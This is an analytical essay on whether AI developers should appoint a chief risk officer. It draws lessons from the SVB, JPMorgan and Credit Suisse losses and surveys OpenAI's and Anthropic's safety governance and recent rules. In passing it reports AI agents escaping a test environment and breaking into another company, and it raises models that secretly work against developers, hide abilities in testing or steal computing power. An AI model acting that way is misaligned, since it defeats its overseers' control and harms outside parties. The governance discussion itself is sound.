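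The vacancy seems to have done less harm than one might expect, because SVB had already bought most of the bonds by the end of 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review, SVB had also broken its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers responded to the breach by changing their model's assumptions about deposits, which did not change the risk itself.

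The CRO had also been in a weak position before leaving. Supervisors began examining SVB's risk management in March 2022. In a letter that May, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and the California regulator told the board that the risk function either had too little authority or was not using the authority it had. Directors on the risk committee had never met privately with the CRO, and they relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance. Management's risk committees could only give advice.

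SVB's CRO looked much stronger in the company's filings. According to those filings, the CRO reported directly to the board's risk committee, which was responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing the CRO (Fortune, 2023). A researcher classifying banks by their published reporting lines would have counted SVB's CRO as independent. This is a reason to be careful with the statistical evidence on reporting lines.

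The vacancy may have mattered more in the second half of 2022. SVB expected interest rates to fall and removed the hedges that would have protected it against a rise. From July, it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could repay depositors who withdrew their money. Managers arranged more funding too slowly and switched to milder assumptions in the tests. Their updates to the board did not properly highlight the problem until November.

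A CRO could have challenged each of these decisions and gone to the directors months earlier. With more time, SVB might have raised capital before its depositors panicked. But by then it already owned the bonds, and the last CRO had never had a private session with the risk committee in which to raise such concerns. In its summary, the Federal Reserve blames the board and senior managers first, then its own supervision and rules, and does not mention the vacancy. The vacancy probably gave the bank less time to prepare, but it is unlikely to have caused the failure.

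SVB's managers knew that the bank was breaking its interest rate limits but chose to protect short-term profits, which seems to have been the biggest problem. Their pay depended on earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk. Directors also lacked information about liquidity, and the CRO lacked authority in practice. Supervisors were also slow to act. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, but its first downgrade since at least 2017 came only in August 2022.

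### JPMorgan Chase

JPMorgan Chase had both a CRO and a board risk committee in 2012, when it lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in the "London whale" trades. The bank had also scored well above average on Ellul and Yerramilli's risk management index before the financial crisis.

The main public account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). According to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*, which summarizes press coverage of the Senate report, one of the bank's risk gauges projected in February 2012 that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, and a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage".

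The warning was close to the eventual loss and reached someone whose job was to manage risk, but that person didn't believe it. This differs from knowingly accepting a danger for profit, and giving the risk manager a higher rank would not have helped. A bank can reduce the danger by having someone with no stake in the trades check any risk measure that risk staff want to disregard.

Other people at the bank had worse information. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes the Senate investigators' finding that the Chief Investment Office, the unit behind the trades, mismarked its positions (recorded them at the wrong value) to hide hundreds of millions of dollars of losses. This is easy to do when a contract has no single market price. Suppose dealers would pay anything from $90 to $92 for a contract, and a trading desk starts recording it at $92 instead of $91. If the desk holds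 $10 billion of such contracts, the change hides a loss of about $110 million. A CRO who relies on the desk's own valuations will underestimate the bank's losses.

The investigators also found that the office manipulated models and disregarded several other signs of growing risk. As at SVB, people changed the measurement when it became inconvenient. A CRO who sets limits but doesn't decide how the bank measures risk against them can lose control of the bank's risk-taking without anyone openly breaking a limit.

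### Credit Suisse and Archegos

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. A committee of Credit Suisse's directors commissioned the law firm Paul, Weiss to write the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which draws on more than 80 interviews and shows in unusual detail how the risk function operated.

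Archegos used swaps to bet on share prices. Credit Suisse paid Archegos any gain on the shares, and Archegos paid the bank any loss. To protect itself, the bank took a deposit, called margin. In 2019 it agreed to cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of about 20% of their value to 7.5%. The deposit also stayed the same in dollars when the shares rose. On a $100 million swap, Archegos would deposit $7.5 million. If the shares doubled, the bank would pay out the gain and still hold only $7.5 million against a $200 million position. A 10% fall would then cost Archegos $20 million, and if it couldn't pay, the bank would be $12.5 million short.

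Credit Suisse's credit risk staff, who were independent of the business, set limits on how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. One limit was $20 million, and by August 2020 the exposure was almost $530 million. But the bank had changed the formula in January, and risk staff no longer trusted the figures. They also had a second measure, the estimated loss in a stress test:

| Date | Estimated loss | Limit | Stress test |
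|---|---|---|---|
| July 16, 2020 | Over $600 million | $250 million | Severe crash |
| July 22, 2020 | $828 million | $250 million | Severe crash |
| September 1, 2020 | Nearly $500 million | $250 million | "Bad week" |
| Early 2021 | Still above the limit | $500 million | "Bad week" |

The business asked for the milder test, and the risk function agreed. Risk staff later doubled the limit themselves, in connection with a review that also lowered Archegos's credit rating. The same review recommended raising the first limit from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guidance set a maximum of $10 million for clients with that rating. The CRO of the investment bank, the division that dealt with Archegos, approved the exception.

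That CRO also co-chaired a new committee on risky clients, which the bank had created after losing $214 million when another fund defaulted in March 2020. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting in September. It set no deadline for ending the breaches and didn't discuss Archegos again for almost six months.

In February 2021, risk staff wanted Archegos to deposit another $1 billion. The business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million. Around the same time, software engineers calculated that the rules already governing Archegos's other trades would require an extra $3 billion. They told the head of the business's own risk unit, who had previously handled sales to Archegos. The investigators found no evidence that he passed the figure to the risk function.

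When the committee discussed Archegos again on March 8, it decided to move the client to stricter margin rules within weeks and to ask for $250 million if there was no progress. Archegos cancelled its calls with the bank and began asking for its excess margin back. Between March 11 and 19, the bank paid it $2.4 billion with the risk function's approval. The group CRO was told about Archegos on March 24, two days before it defaulted, and did not recall having heard of it before.

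The group CRO lacked information, but the people below had both the information and the authority to act. The bank had a contractual right to demand more margin at three days' notice, and by late February no payment could go to Archegos without the risk function's consent. They held back because they were afraid of losing a client. Some junior risk staff raised the alarm, but the investigators found that senior risk staff did not back them with any urgency.

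A more senior or independent group CRO would not have solved this problem without a way to hear about it. A simple rule might have solved it, such as reporting any breach that lasts more than a month to the group CRO and any that lasts more than two months to the board's risk committee. Managers could still have ended a breach by raising the limit, so the rule would also have to cover changes to limits and tests. After the loss, Credit Suisse introduced strict time limits for ending breaches.

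The bank's directors stood to benefit from an account that blamed people below them, and the finding about the group CRO is based on people's memories. The sequence of breached limits is more reliable because it comes from the bank's own records, and it reflects badly on the bank. Credit Suisse (2021) acknowledged the findings in its published response.

### Why failures are a biased sample

These three cases show how a warning can fail to prevent a loss. They can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because they were chosen for losses in the billions. If a CRO talks a bank out of a disastrous trade, there is no loss for a Senate hearing to investigate.

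In a hypothetical group of 100 large banks, 90 have a capable CRO. Over ten years, 10% of those 90 suffer a huge loss, as do 40% of the other ten. That makes nine huge losses at banks with a capable CRO and four at the rest. Banks with a capable CRO are only a quarter as likely to suffer such a loss, but anyone who studied only the 13 losses would find a capable CRO at nine of the 13 banks and might decide that CROs are useless.

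Ignored warnings are misleading in the same way. Suppose risk staff at these banks raise 200 serious warnings, and executives act on 180 of them. Of the 20 they ignore, 15 come to nothing and five are followed by huge losses. Investigators will find an ignored warning before each of the five losses, even though executives acted on nine warnings out of ten, and they won't hear about the other 15 that were ignored. JPMorgan's risk manager looks foolish because the $6.3 billion projection was nearly right. To judge whether distrusting the gauge was reasonable at the time, we would need to know how often it had projected large losses that never happened.

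Investigators who know that a bank failed also tend to pick out the facts that point to failure. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its SVB review warns that staff wrote the review with the benefit of hindsight and in less than seven weeks. The review's summary adds that it is hard to tell from a single failure how much blame belongs to managers, supervisors, rules and economic conditions.

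A fairer test would compare banks that faced the same danger, whether or not they lost money. Other banks also financed Archegos's trades, and their files would show whether their risk staff demanded more margin, and how early. For SVB, the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentions a June 2022 staff report listing the banks with the largest unrealized losses relative to their capital. Some smaller banks ranked above SVB. A researcher could check which of them had a CRO at the time, what the CRO told the board, and what happened to each bank.

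## Who is responsible for risk at AI developers

SVB disclosed in its public filings that it had a CRO who reported to the board's risk committee, although that reporting line worked badly in practice. It is harder to tell who does the equivalent job at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month, OpenAI reorganized the staff responsible for preventing such incidents.

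### OpenAI's safety posts

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a CRO used to be the head of preparedness, whose team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and how to contain them. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 with base pay of up to $555,000. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman gave it to Dylan Scandinaro the following February.

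The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had a separate job, and in July he was leaving. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

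Accounts differ on whether the preparedness team still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still existed and that the leaders for each subject all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". In both accounts, different people are in charge of different dangers. The statement Constantin quotes doesn't mention Scandinaro, so his position is unclear.

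| Person or group | Role | Answers to | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks | Study what models can do in each area | Saachi Jain | August 2026 |
| Saachi Jain | Head of safety | Mia Glaese | July–August 2026 |
| Mia Glaese | Vice-president of research and safety | Not stated | July 2026 |
| Safety Advisory Group | May review decisions to move a model to the next stage | Advises OpenAI's leadership | November 2026 |
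| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees those decisions | Part of the OpenAI Foundation's board | November 2026 |

None of these people has the title of CRO. Jain's job looks the most similar because she receives reports on several kinds of risk and can combine them. Someone needs to combine them, for the same reason that banks moved away from managing each risk separately. A model might stay within both the cyber leader's and the self-improvement leader's limits, yet be able to steal computing power and use it to train a more capable successor.

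But Jain is at least two levels below the chief executive, and her superior is also responsible for research. Neither arrangement would meet the Basel Committee's standards for a bank's CRO. OpenAI's changes came to light through a leaked memo and a newspaper report, which would not meet those standards either. Constantin notes that the company had not previously named the executive in charge of the preparedness work.

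### Who can stop a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages in a model's life. Researchers first train and test it in a sealed environment, then employees use it for practical work, and finally customers get access. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it has paused training and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

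The company's safety staff can therefore delay a model, at least when its leaders agree with them, but it is less clear what happens when they disagree. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which would allow some decisions to go ahead without the group. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group made recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he chose made the final decision. Similarly, management's risk committees at SVB could only give advice.

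The board's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, leads the committee, and *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) suggests that he may have one of the most important roles in the technology industry.

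In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he joined the board of the nonprofit foundation and became an observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the commercial arm, where he can hear discussions but can't vote on plans or budget.

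### Anthropic and the large technology companies

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a role more clearly linked to its safety rules. In October 2024 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also became Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Kaplan was far more senior than Jain, but he was responsible for both advancing the science and enforcing limits on it, which the Basel Committee calls dual hatting.

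Anthropic also has a head of safeguards. Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic's New Safety Lead; The Startup Making Nvidia's Software Easier To Use* that the company hired Dave Orr from Google for the job, apparently in 2025, to succeed Vinay Rao.

Google, Microsoft and Meta are much larger companies with many other products, so they have risk staff for reasons unrelated to AI. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) found that big technology companies usually had both a risk management team and internal auditors. But the risk teams mostly dealt with dangers to the business, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, and the auditors often neglected the harm that AI might do to society. If one of these companies appointed a CRO, that person might spend most of their time on privacy fines and supply problems, so outsiders could learn little from the appointment alone about who was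 monitoring the company's AI models.

### What the EU and California require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 covers responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company must decide and write down who will assess whether its risk management works, and that the results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

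The code does mention a CRO, though only as an example. It describes one way to meet the commitment, which is to divide the work into four parts:

- A board committee or an independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create.
- Another executive, such as a CRO, supports and monitors them.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, checks that the whole arrangement works.

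The executive in the third part should not also run research or product development. OpenAI has signed the code. Glaese does not seem to fit that description, because she is in charge of both research and safety. OpenAI could instead cite Jain, but she reports to Glaese. The company may also be able to meet the commitment another way.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance practices for making sure the company follows it. The law lets the company choose these practices and doesn't name a CRO or any other post.

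SB 53 also addresses warnings that never reach a company's leaders. It requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A similar rule might have helped the junior risk staff at Credit Suisse, but Archegos collapsed within weeks of the final warnings, so a quarterly report could easily have come too late.

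### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Microsoft was not among the signatories. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes, and it sets out four layers of control:

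1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everything and receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors.

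This list does not include a CRO. The second layer comes closest, but the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) refers only to "an internal team". A company could satisfy it with a small group several levels below the chief executive. The accord also doesn't specify whether that team is a risk function, which helps design the controls, or internal audit, which shouldn't.

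The Federal Reserve's rules for large banks are much more specific, as this comparison shows:

| | Board oversight | Executive in charge of risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve rules for large banks | Separate risk committee, meeting at least quarterly | CRO required | Binding |
| EU code of practice | Board or equivalent body receives assessments | CRO given as an example | Voluntary to sign |
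| SB 53 | Directors see employees' anonymous reports | No post named | Binding |
| White House accord | Independent board committee | No post named | Voluntary |

The accord goes further than the bank rules by calling for an outside check on how well the safeguards work, but the signatories still have to decide what that check involves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government won't appoint a common auditor, and there is no single method of testing. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help write the rules that auditors use to judge them.

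### What outside assessors can see

OpenAI's first steps under the accord show how much depends on those details. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four organizations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
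- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

All four will mostly examine models and the safeguards around them. None of their listed assignments covers whether OpenAI's safety staff can overrule its research leaders. That question became more pressing the same week, when California sued the company. The state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents revealed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court has not yet tested these claims.

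The assessors also have limited access to employees, although Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has said that if its assessors are contacted by an employee who isn't on an approved list, they must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

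OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That's a fair reply for a new programme, but the most important information may be held by someone nobody thought to list, like the software engineers at Credit Suisse.

### Schuett's plan for a separate risk officer

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines model. In his version, the people who lead research projects and products form the first line. They are responsible for the risks of their own work and answer to executives such as the chief scientific officer. A CRO leads the risk team in the second line and is the one person accountable for the risk management process. The CRO reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Internal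 auditors, in the third line, report to the board's audit committee.

Schuett's sample organization chart puts the head of alignment in the first line, under the chief scientific officer. On this view, OpenAI did nothing unusual when it placed safety researchers under a research leader, because making a model safe is part of building it. But the reported structure lacks a second group, outside research, whose job is to challenge those researchers. Schuett thinks companies should probably not give this job to their existing safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

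Schuett gives three reasons to adopt the model. It could reveal risks that nobody is managing, for instance because two teams each assume the other is responsible. It could expose precautions that seem adequate but don't work. And it would give directors a source of information other than the executives they oversee. He considers the second reason one of the strongest, but that benefit depends mainly on the auditors rather than the CRO.

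Schuett argues that outside auditors may not be able to do all this, because they may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and an audit covers only one point in time. The restrictions on OpenAI's assessors support his argument, although OpenAI plans longer engagements than a traditional audit.

The three lines of defense model has a poor record of preventing disasters in banks. Critics say that risk staff may adopt the attitudes of the profit-seekers they work with, may not know enough to challenge them, or may not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Schuett accepts these points but doesn't think they discredit the whole model. He found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk, and he calls his own case for it theoretical.

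In 2023 he found no sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the model. He noted that the laboratories usually had no dedicated risk team either, though OpenAI was an exception with its new preparedness team.

At least one expert survey has covered CROs directly. In 2023, Schuett and several co-authors asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices, including having a CRO, and 51 people replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50, so the result shows that having a CRO is uncontroversial among such experts, but not that they thought it especially important.

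### Auditing the safety rules

Gomez and colleagues take up Schuett's third line and ask what internal auditors at an AI company would examine. They distinguish three levels of audit. An audit of the model tests whether it has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards block harmful requests. This evidence is the most direct, but it goes out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems checks, for example, who has access to unreleased models and how well the company protects them from theft. An audit of governance looks at who can approve a release or override a control, and how staff pass warnings up the company.

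Governance audits are the cheapest of the three, and their findings stay valid longest because organizations change more slowly than models. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was auditing AI developers in this way. Such an audit could look for the pattern that preceded several of the large bank losses, in which a limit stopped constraining the bank once it became inconvenient. For example, an auditor could list every model that failed a safety test, then check whether the company changed the model or the test.

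Major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a company audited once a year could release three models between audits. More frequent audits would keep up better but would take more of the developers' and safety staff's time. The paper suggests auditing different things at different intervals.

Auditors also need to see test results, incident records and sometimes computer code, and every additional person with access could leak them. Hiring an outside firm for all audits increases this risk, but a company that uses only its own employees may struggle to convince people that they are independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists and decides how much each one can see.

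### Problems that a new post would inherit

A CRO at an AI developer would also need methods for measuring risk, and many of these are still unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists unresolved problems at each stage of the process, from planning through identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks. It sorts them into three kinds: those where scientists disagree, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it well.

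An executive with enough authority could do the most about the last kind. Changing who reports to whom can't settle a scientific disagreement about how dangerous a model is, but a chief risk officer could insist that the board hear about it.

The paper offers no solutions and little discussion of who should be in charge. To keep the project manageable, its 29 authors leave out monitoring, reporting and communication, which other proposals call risk governance. They warn that an area may have few listed problems only because it is poorly understood.

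Risk management standards define risk in different ways. ISO 31000, a general standard for organizations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by how likely people are to suffer harm and how severe the harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues, who point out this difference, give priority to Guide 51. A CRO who came from a bank would be more used to the ISO 31000 definition, and a developer that wanted its CRO to protect the public would have to write the Guide 51 definition into the job description.

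## Should AI developers appoint a chief risk officer?

The case for a CRO at an AI developer rests on four premises:

1. Someone has to be responsible for the harm that a company's models might do.
2. Directors need information about that harm from someone other than the people building the models.
3. Banks have been safer when their risk staff had more authority and independence.
4. AI developers resemble banks closely enough for the same to be true of them.

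Few people would deny that someone should be responsible for harms or that directors need independent information, but a company could meet both needs without a CRO. The comparison with banks is more doubtful.

### Someone to own the harm

Most AI developers haven't clearly said who is responsible for the dangers of their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Eight of the 12 scored 25% or less for saying who is responsible for each risk. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored above 25%.

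These scores are based on documents, and a company may be better organized than its policy suggests. The scores also aren't evidence that developers need a CRO, because a developer without one loses marks whether or not a CRO would have made it safer. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on aviation and nuclear power and shares an author, Siméon Campos, with the study.

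The owner could instead be the head of research. Schuett would divide responsibility between research executives and a CRO, but he reports a common complaint about such arrangements: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". To avoid this, a developer would have to write down who is responsible for what. For example, researchers might be responsible for whether a model can break into other companies' computers, and the CRO for whether someone tested this properly and told the board the result.

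### Information for the board

Outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. Schuett argues that they need an independent ally inside the company, by which he mainly means internal auditors. He treats the CRO's reports to the risk committee as a complement to internal audit.

Auditors are more independent than a CRO, but a CRO can object before the company makes a decision. Schuett notes that people in other industries often think internal auditors step in too late. Early objections are especially useful at an AI developer, because once a company has paid for the final training run, it has a strong reason to release the model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends doing risk work before that run, when it is less of a burden.

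Under the White House accord, each company's board committee is to receive reports from internal staff and outside evaluators, which may give directors some of this information without a CRO. But if the internal staff work for the head of research, the committee will still lack an independent source who knows the company's plans in advance.

### What carries over from banks

The bank studies support a narrower claim than the third premise. Ellul and Yerramilli linked stronger risk functions to modestly lower tail risk, but could not separate the CRO's contribution from the board committee's. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no clear benefit when the law forced banks to appoint a CRO, and Pernell and colleagues linked CROs to riskier derivatives. Berg's mortgage study is the best evidence that an independent reviewer prevents bad decisions, but the reviewers he studied were not CROs.

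AI developers resemble banks in some ways. Both can profit from risks whose worst consequences fall on other people, and outsiders find it hard to judge how dangerous their products are. But Schuett warns that even good evidence from other industries might not apply to AI developers, because they concentrate on research and their general-purpose products create a wider range of risks.

The bank studies mostly measured losses to the bank and its investors, while much of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders. Suppose a developer expects to earn $500 million from releasing a model, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The company would pay only $5 billion of that before it went bankrupt.

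| | Expected gain | Expected cost of an accident | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the company | $500 million | $50 million | +$450 million |
| For everyone, including the company | $500 million | $1 billion | −$500 million |

A CRO who protects only the company would approve a release that is good for the company even if it could harm the public. Evidence that CROs reduce shareholders' losses therefore doesn't show that they would protect the public. For that, the company would also need to tell them to count harm to outsiders.

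Banks also have long records of losses, and rules on how much capital they must hold. When a bank's lending exceeds a limit, the CRO can show by how much. AI developers have few such limits. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a developer that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 75% for governance but only 28% for analysing risks. They suggest that good governance methods already exist and developers haven't adopted them, while good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a developer could appoint a CRO quickly, but the CRO would have few good ways to measure risk. *Corporate Governance for Frontier AI Labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues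 that it is hard to standardize how developers assess risk because the field is immature.

A bank's CRO can also get support from supervisors. American bank examiners can raise concerns about a bank's controls and, for serious problems, issue a "matter requiring attention". Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) describes the OCC's new guidance to its examiners on banks' use of AI agents. The guidance creates no new rules, but examiners may still look into weak controls. A CRO who wants tighter control of an AI agent that moves customers' money can point to what an examiner might ask.

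A CRO at the company that built the agent would have weaker regulatory backing. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its own safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the $500 million in the example. Supervision doesn't guarantee that executives will listen, since SVB failed with 31 supervisory findings unresolved. But a CRO without supervisory backing depends almost entirely on the board.

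Finally, AI risks can change with each new model. Older industries became safer partly by learning from accidents, but some AI accidents could be irreversible. Stelling and colleagues add that a model might hide dangerous abilities during testing, a problem banks don't have when they review mortgages.

These differences make a CRO less likely to succeed at an AI developer than at a bank, but no less necessary, because AI developers face weaker supervision and no capital rules and so rely more on their internal checks. The evidence from banks is therefore a reason to try a strong, independent check on decisions, but it doesn't show how much safer that check would make a developer.

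### Objections and replies

A developer could appoint a CRO just to look responsible. Stelling and colleagues show how easily a developer can weaken a public commitment. One version of Google DeepMind's safety framework named three councils involved in governing its risks, but the next mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". A developer could remove a CRO's powers in the same way. If it published those powers and explained any change to them, outsiders could at least notice. Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

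Researchers might also check their own work less carefully once the company has a CRO, as the licensing explanation of the bank derivatives results suggests. Suppose researchers catch 90% of a model's dangerous flaws before the appointment, and the CRO would catch half of those they miss. The appointment makes the company safer only if researchers still catch more than 80%. If they had been catching 98%, they would have to stay above 96%. So the more careful researchers already are, the smaller the drop in their catch rate that would make the appointment harmful. The company can reduce this danger by keeping researchers responsible for flaws and recording how many they find before the CRO's review.

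A CRO may also come to see the job as helping the company grow, as Pernell thinks many did at American banks. Pay could encourage this. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reports that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. A CRO who owned a lot of shares would have a personal reason to approve a model that might raise the share price. The board can remove that incentive by changing how the CRO is paid, but this won't help if the CRO believes that faster growth is worth the risk. The job description would also have to say that preventing harm to the public comes first.

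Another objection is that developers already have people in charge of safety, and a CRO might only make it harder to tell who is responsible for it. At OpenAI, these people include Saachi Jain and perhaps Dylan Scandinaro, with whom Sam Altman planned to make changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

This is a good objection to adding a post, but not to changing an existing one. ISACA's *The New Role of the Chief Artificial Intelligence Risk Officer*, which is about companies in general, proposes an officer who would build AI risk management from scratch, including training for executives and directors. A frontier developer has already done some of that work, so it could instead give one of its safety leaders a CRO's independence.

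Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an obvious candidate for chief risk officer (CRO). Stelling and colleagues report that the officer's duties include approving the training or release of models, and that it is unclear whether the officer makes these decisions or challenges them. Some banks let a CRO block a loan but not approve one. Anthropic could similarly let the officer block the training or release of a model but not approve it.

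A developer could also use a committee. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. A committee is harder to pressure than one person, but each member can leave an unpopular objection to the others, as happened at Credit Suisse.

The hardest objection to answer is that if a CRO delays a model for three months and a rival releases an equally dangerous one in the meantime, the public may be no safer. This objection applies mainly to harm from customers' use of a model. It is weaker when the danger arises inside the company, as when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, because a delay then prevents harm that no rival was about to cause. A CRO's powers should therefore cover training and internal use as well as public release.

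### Three designs

The title "chief risk officer" could describe very different jobs. This table compares three versions.

| | Title only | Executive under the chief executive | Officer with protected powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the board | Occasional presentations | Regular reports, usually through the chief executive | Private meetings with the board's risk committee |
| Dismissal | Chief executive decides | Chief executive decides | Committee must agree and record the reasons |
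| Pay | Same bonus scheme as other executives | Partly tied to growth | Set by the committee and not tied to growth |
| Power over a model | None | Can advise against release | Can delay training, internal use or release |
| Likely way to fail | Other executives ignore the CRO | CRO avoids conflict with the chief executive | CRO becomes isolated, or never uses the power |

A CRO in title only may be worse than none, because the appointment could reassure directors and researchers without anyone checking the models more carefully.

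A CRO who reports to the chief executive can do much more, because they hear about plans early and can change them without a formal dispute. Holmquist described his work at Customers Bank this way. This arrangement works well if the chief executive takes the dangers seriously, but it fails when the chief executive is pushing for the release, which is when an AI developer most needs a check.

Protected powers are meant for that situation. For example, a company might let the CRO delay a model for 30 days. Only the board's risk committee could extend the delay, and the chief executive could ask the committee to end it early. The CRO would explain the decision in writing, and so would the committee if it overruled the CRO.

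Suppose a 30-day delay costs $10 million a day, or $300 million in total. If an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the delay is worth its cost to society when it lowers the chance of an accident by at least 0.3 percentage points. But a company that would pay only $5 billion of the damage would need a reduction of 6 points. In the earlier example the chance of an accident was 1%, so no delay could reduce it by that much, and a CRO who counted only the company's losses would never use the power to delay.

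An officer with protected powers is therefore the best of the three designs if the aim is to protect the public. The main danger is that researchers might start to see the CRO as the "risk police" and stop sharing information. The Federal Reserve's rules for large banks suggest a way to limit this danger. The CRO could report to both the chief executive and the risk committee and attend the meetings where executives plan new models, but the chief executive could not dismiss the CRO alone.

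### Which features have evidence behind them

The bank research supports some of these features much better than others.

| Feature | Closest evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by someone outside the business | Berg's mortgage study | Strong for routine loans, untested for rare decisions |
| Pay not tied to growth | Fixed salaries in Berg's study; Landier and colleagues' model | Nobody has tested it separately |
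| Senior rank and high relative pay | Ellul and Yerramilli's index | Modest, and only for the index as a whole |
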